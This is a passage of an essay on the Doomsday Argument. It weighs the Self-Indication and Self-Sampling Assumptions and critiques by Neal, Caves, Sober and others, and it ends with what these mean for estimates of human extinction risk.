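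In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), Bostrom and Ćirković find no such reluctance among cosmologists, most of whom probably think the universe is infinite. They also change the example so that Olum's suggestion doesn't help. In the new version the two theories describe universes of the same size, but one universe is a trillion times more densely populated. The philosopher bets heavily on the crowded universe and loses. The experiment had a one in a million chance of misleading everyone, so he still thinks the crowded universe is a million times more likely, and he accepts the same bet again.

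The philosopher certainly looks foolish, but he loses because the story places him in the sparse universe. If we pool the philosophers in all the universes that might have existed, as the Self-Indication Assumption requires, those who lose are a tiny minority. Bostrom says, in discussing the Cro-Magnon, that a method can be sound even if it misleads people in exceptional circumstances, and the same defence applies to the philosopher. Neal thinks a preference for the more crowded universe may well be justified when the theories agree on size, but that we can't draw a clear conclusion when they disagree on it, as in Bostrom's original version.

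Adelstein gives several replies in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024). One is that nobody should be completely sure of the Self-Indication Assumption, so even someone who accepts it should take the result of the experiment seriously. Another is that the alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is just as presumptuous. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans exactly like us. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, it would be extraordinary for us to come so late, so a philosopher could tell the archaeologists that their data must be wrong.

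Adelstein objects mainly to the predictions that the doomsday shift produces. Imagine a bomb that will destroy the world only if a machine that picks a number from 1 to 50 at random picks 47. There are no other serious dangers, and if the world survives, the total number of people who ever live will be 1,000 times larger. The chance of a 47 is 2 per cent, but the doomsday shift raises it to about 95 per cent. Under the Self-Indication Assumption it stays at 2 per cent. That assumption can make us confident that a past event happened because it would have led to more people, but past events often leave evidence in the present. Adelstein thinks it is much stranger to be confident about how a machine will behave because of what would happen afterwards.

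Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001), had already answered a similar complaint from Olum by distinguishing physical chance from degree of belief. On his view, the machine's chance of picking 47 is still 2 per cent and only our confidence changes, so future people don't influence the machine. But we would still have to expect a 47 from a machine we know to be fair, which Adelstein finds unbelievable.

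This is a serious problem for the doomsayers, and I-am-typical reasoning doesn't easily solve it. The presumptuous philosopher thought experiment is a serious problem for their opponents too, but it concerns the number of observers in the universe, and most of us have much weaker expectations about that than about a fair machine.

### Neal's objection to the 1/N factor

Neal doesn't think we need either assumption. He recommends taking into account everything you remember, but only as the information that somebody with those memories exists. Your memories include your birth rank, and the chance that the person born at that rank would have the rest of your memories doesn't depend on how many people are born later. So your memories rule out any total below your rank but don't favour any of the remaining totals over the others, and the factor 1/N doesn't enter the calculation. In his example,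 humanity is equally likely to die out after 100 billion people or to colonise the galaxy and reach 100 trillion. Without the factor, the odds of colonisation stay even instead of falling to 1 in 1,000.

He also describes people for whom the factor gives strange results. Suppose you live in a Himalayan village of about 100 people and learn from visitors that it is the highest in the world. From what they tell you, the world's population could equally well be a few million or a few billion. The Doomsday Argument's reasoning implies that the larger figure is 1,000 times less likely than the smaller one, because you are among the 100 highest people. Or suppose that an asteroid is about to strike the far side of the Earth from your remote island, so that you will be the last human to die. The same reasoning implies that you should suspect historians of greatly exaggerating how many people lived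 before you.

Brewer and colleagues defend the 1/N factor against Neal. Like him, they include the chance that someone with your memories exists, but they multiply it by the chance that you would be that person among everyone who ever lives, which brings back the factor. They accept that the last survivor should lower her estimate of how many people came before her. But they say that in practice she could hardly know she was the last, and would have so much information about the past that the factor would make little difference.

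Their more general answer, which they illustrate with people born in Monaco, is that sound inference can mislead someone whose data are untypical. They are reassured because such data are improbable in advance. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects a method just because it sometimes misleads people. But Neal and Adelstein object that the villager's conclusion would be unreasonable given what the villager knows, even if it were true.

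The reassurance also depends on the 1/N factor it is meant to defend. In the coin-toss example, under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the chance of being an early person in the large history is 1/2 for the coin times 1/1,000 for being early, or 1 in 2,000. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you are as likely to be an early person in the large history as in the small one, so the people the argument misleads are no rarer than the people it guides correctly. Brewer and colleagues say that if you think a model makes misleading data too improbable, you should change the model. Neal could reply that this is why he leaves out the 1/N.

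## What does this mean for estimates of extinction risk?

Gott's best-known forecast of human survival uses the age of our species rather than birth rank. Caves reports that Gott applies his usual 95 per cent range to that age, about 200,000 years, and concludes that *Homo sapiens* will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* bases its forecast on births. There is a 50 per cent chance that we are in the middle half of all humans who will ever be born. If so, the 117 billion people born so far make up between 25 and 75 per cent of the total, and the total is between 156 and 468 billion. That leaves between 39 and 351 billion births. At the current 132 million a year, the last human will be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now.

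Gott's method gives humanity a 50% chance of lasting another 200,000 years, but the method based on births reduces that to 886 years, because people are being born much faster now than for most of the past. If you treat yourself as a random human, you have to count births, since a random human is more likely to be born when births are frequent.

Counting births makes the forecast depend on future birth rates:

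| Births per year from now on | Years until 39 billion more births | Years until 351 billion more births |
|---|---|---|
| 132 million, growing by 1% a year | 138 | 333 |
| 132 million | 295 | 2,659 |
| 66 million | 591 | 5,318 |
| 13.2 million | 2,955 | 26,591 |

If births instead fell by 1 per cent a year indefinitely, only about 13 billion more people would ever be born. Bostrom points out in *The Doomsday Argument* that humanity could survive for millions of years without exceeding the predicted number of births if the population were much smaller or people lived much longer.

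### The Berlin Wall and Broadway

Gott offers his past predictions as evidence that his rule works. The Berlin Wall fell within the range he gave in 1969, but he had given that range only a 50 per cent chance, so this one success is weak evidence for the rule.

His predictions about theatre are a better test. On 27 May 1993, the day his *Nature* paper appeared, 44 shows were running on and off Broadway, and Gott gave a 95 per cent range for how much longer each would run. According to Scientific American, 37 had closed by the time of his 2001 book, all within their ranges. But the ranges were very wide. *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days, and Caves gives its range as 100 more days to 415 more years.

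The philosopher Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, compares this to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. He also reports a stricter test by an anonymous referee. For each of the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002, the referee calculated how far through its run it had been on Gott's chosen day. If we divide each run into tenths, the numbers of shows from the first tenth to the last are 4, 2, 4, 4, 6, 3, 2, 4, 5 and 4. An even spread would put 3.8 in each. Twenty shows were in the first half of their runs and 18 in the second, so Gott's rule does very well here, although the count leaves out the six shows that were still running, which had the longest futures.

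We can't infer from this success how long any particular show will last. Suppose every show ran for exactly two years and new ones opened at a steady rate. On any day, the shows would be spread evenly through their runs, and Gott's rule would score just as well. But a show that had been open for 18 months would have exactly six months left, whereas the rule would give it a 50% chance of running for at least another 18 months. The rule's predictions would be too long for old shows and too short for new ones, and the errors would balance out.

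### Caves's bet about dogs

Caves tried to get Gott to bet on cases where the errors don't balance out. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50 per cent chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would die before then, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. If his rule was right, Gott could expect to make $3,000 on the six bets.

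Gott refused the bet. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying "I don't do bets" and objecting that the choice of dogs was biased. He expected his 95 per cent formula to be right for about 95 per cent of all 24 dogs. When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs had died before doubling their ages, so he would have won $6,000.

Gott's objection is correct, but it concedes what matters. His rule works for a dog picked without regard to age, and he wants to use it for a species whose age he knows. Once you know that something has lasted for a time t, Caves argues, you should rule out all shorter lifespans and otherwise keep your prior as it was:

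P(lasts at least kt, given that it has lasted t) = P(lasts at least kt) ÷ P(lasts at least t).

The probabilities on the right come from the prior. The result is 1/k, as Gott's rule requires, only if the prior probability of lasting at least a given time is inversely proportional to that time. Caves thinks such a prior is reasonable when you can't identify any relevant time scale, such as the normal lifespan of a dog.

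This objection seems right for dogs and walls, but it is less decisive against the Doomsday Argument. Gott could have visited Berlin before the Wall was built or after it had gone, so finding it standing was some evidence that it would stand for a long time. In Caves's calculation, this evidence exactly cancels the shift towards a short life. The same cancellation would apply to humanity only if your existence were evidence of a long human history. The Self-Indication Assumption implies that it is, but doomsayers deny this.

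### Can we test the sampling assumptions?

Sober thinks Gott and Leslie both make empirical claims about sampling, and that the evidence is against those claims. Gott's rule implies that an older species will probably outlast a younger one. Sober contrasts this with the biologist Leigh Van Valen's finding that, within a given group, the age of a genus or family made no difference to its chance of extinction. Gott says his rule is for cases where we have no such data. Sober replies that most biologists would then tell you to collect some.

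Sober argues against Leslie using organisations he himself has joined: a coin collectors' association as a child, an orchestra as a teenager, a sailing club when he moved to Wisconsin, and later the American Philosophical Association. Suppose they all began at the same time and all still exist. Sober argues that if his place in each one's history were random, the ones he joined earlier should tend to close earlier. He gives no figures, but he is surely right that there is no such tendency.

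However, Leslie's assumption doesn't predict a link between joining a club early and the club closing early. Suppose two clubs are both 50 years old, and each was equally likely from the start to last 60 years or 600. You joined one in its 10th year and the other in its 40th. If you joined at a random point in each club's life, joining in the 10th year is ten times as probable for a 60-year club as for a 600-year one, and so is joining in the 40th. You should therefore expect the same future for both clubs. A link would appear only if Sober included clubs that had already closed, and he excludes them because you can't join a club after it has closed.

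Sober's more basic objection is that no chance process gave him a random place in human history, though he accepts comparisons with urns when such a process is at work. Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that the argument assumes no such process: "We don't postulate a time-travelling stochastic stork!" The Self-Sampling Assumption is a rule about how confident to be. In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (2001) doubts that there is any well-defined physical chance of having a particular birth rank.

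Treating the assumption as only a rule about confidence is a good answer to Sober's complaint, because the prisoners in the blue and red cells didn't need a lottery to apply it. But on that reading, the closing dates of Broadway shows can't support the assumption.

### How much the prior matters

In Korb and Oliver's example of 2,048 equally likely totals for the number of people who will ever live, the Doomsday Argument lowers the expected total from 1,054 billion to 562 billion, a fall of about 47 per cent. Bostrom calls this quite a big shift, but he gives the starting figure as 994 billion, which is the expected number of people still to be born. His figure makes the fall slightly too small, at about 43 per cent.

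The effect on near-term estimates is much larger. The shift raises the chance that at most 13 billion more people will be born, about a century of births at today's rate, from 0.7 per cent on this prior to 6 per cent.

Korb and Oliver object that you can make the expected total number of humans as large as you like by allowing larger totals. This is true, but it doesn't weaken the Doomsday Argument's shift towards smaller totals. If the largest possible total is a thousand times higher, the argument still reduces the expected total by about 81 per cent. Bostrom adds that the same trick would work against any forecast of extinction. During the Cuban missile crisis, you could have reassured yourself just by considering larger future populations. He also finds it implausible to treat all totals as equally probable. A total between 100 billion and 500 billion seems much more likely to him than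 one in a range of the same width that starts at a hundred billion billion.

Bostrom recommends using a prior based on evidence about threats to our survival. With that prior, the argument would show that we had underestimated the risk of extinction, but not how large the risk is.

### A risk of 0.2 per cent a year?

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) puts the risk of extinction at about 0.2 per cent a year for the rest of this century. He also puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 13 per cent, which works out to about 0.17 per cent a year. He gives humanity an even chance of lasting about another 700 years if births stay at 140 million a year.

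Simpson's calculation leads to Gott's rule, with births in place of years. Under that rule, the risk in any one year is roughly the number of births that year divided by the number of births so far. With 132 million births a year and 117 billion so far, the risk is about 0.11 per cent a year. Simpson uses about 100 billion for the births so far and allows for a large error in that number. Nuclear weapons and pandemics don't enter the calculation, and if the number of births halved tomorrow, so would the estimated risk. The figure is therefore very hard to accept as an estimate of the danger we are in.

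Simpson also says his result is the same under the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption. He imagines a universe with many civilisations of unknown sizes and treats each of us as a random observer from all of them. A universe with a thousand civilisations of 200 billion people each has as many observers as one with a single civilisation of 200 trillion, so the Self-Indication Assumption doesn't favour either. But a thousand times as many people have ranks like ours in the universe with small civilisations. Our low rank is therefore evidence that civilisations are generally small, and so that ours is too.

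This works only because Simpson assumes that the total number of observers doesn't depend on the size of civilisations. On that assumption, if civilisations are a thousand times smaller, there have to be a thousand times as many of them. It's hard to see why, since the number of civilisations presumably depends on factors such as how many planets are habitable and how often intelligent life evolves on them, and neither depends on how long civilisations last.

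Suppose instead that the number of civilisations is the same whether they are small or large. A universe of large civilisations then has a thousand times more observers, and the Self-Indication Assumption favours it by a factor of a thousand, which cancels the evidence from our rank. In Simpson's model, the probability of each total N would be proportional to 1/N instead of 1/N². Those probabilities add up to infinity, so the model would give no forecast. His result therefore doesn't avoid the dispute about the Self-Indication Assumption.

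Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, argues from our importance instead of our birth rank. Many people think that we live at an unusually dangerous time and that humanity will be safe for a very long time if it survives. If so, what we do now matters more than almost anything later people could do. A random human is much less likely to be so important in a long history than in a short one. With numbers like those in Bostrom's example, this raises a 5 per cent chance of early extinction to about 98 per cent. Mogensen thinks this argument survives the objections that defeat the one from birth rank. But he leans towards concluding instead that we have much less power over the distant future than we suppose.

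### Bostrom's verdict

In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom finds the argument inconclusive because reasonable people can choose different reference classes. He explains this with a machine that tosses a coin. The machine creates ten people in numbered cells if the coin lands tails, and a hundred if it lands heads. In the morning, nobody knows their cell number. In the afternoon, you learn that yours is 7.

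If your reference class is everyone the machine creates, you should now be 10/11 confident of tails, which is the doomsday shift. Bostrom thinks you can also treat yourself as a random moment in somebody's life and choose a class of moments like yours. In the afternoon, people in cells 1 to 10 know their cell numbers but not how the coin landed, while anyone in cells 11 to 100 knows it landed heads. If your class includes only the afternoon moments of people who are still unsure, a tenth of it is in cell 7 however the coin landed. Learning your number then gives you no evidence about the coin, so you stay at 50 per cent.

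This looks like a failure to update on new evidence. Bostrom replies that you have also lost information, because in the morning you knew that you didn't know which cell you were in, and this is no longer true. He says you may treat that loss as relevant. Similarly, people who know they were born early and don't know how long humanity will last are in a different position from people born trillions of births later. If you put the two groups in different reference classes, your birth rank doesn't change your estimate of extinction risk.

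Mogensen isn't persuaded that this defeats the argument, because we have to choose a reference class whenever we reason from frequencies. That is true, but here one defensible choice can leave a 5 per cent risk unchanged while another raises it to 98 per cent, and more evidence about asteroids or wars wouldn't tell us which to use. Bostrom doesn't think that every choice is acceptable, "only that more than one thing goes". On his view, someone who puts all humans in one class may accept the doomsday shift but can't show that anyone else has to.
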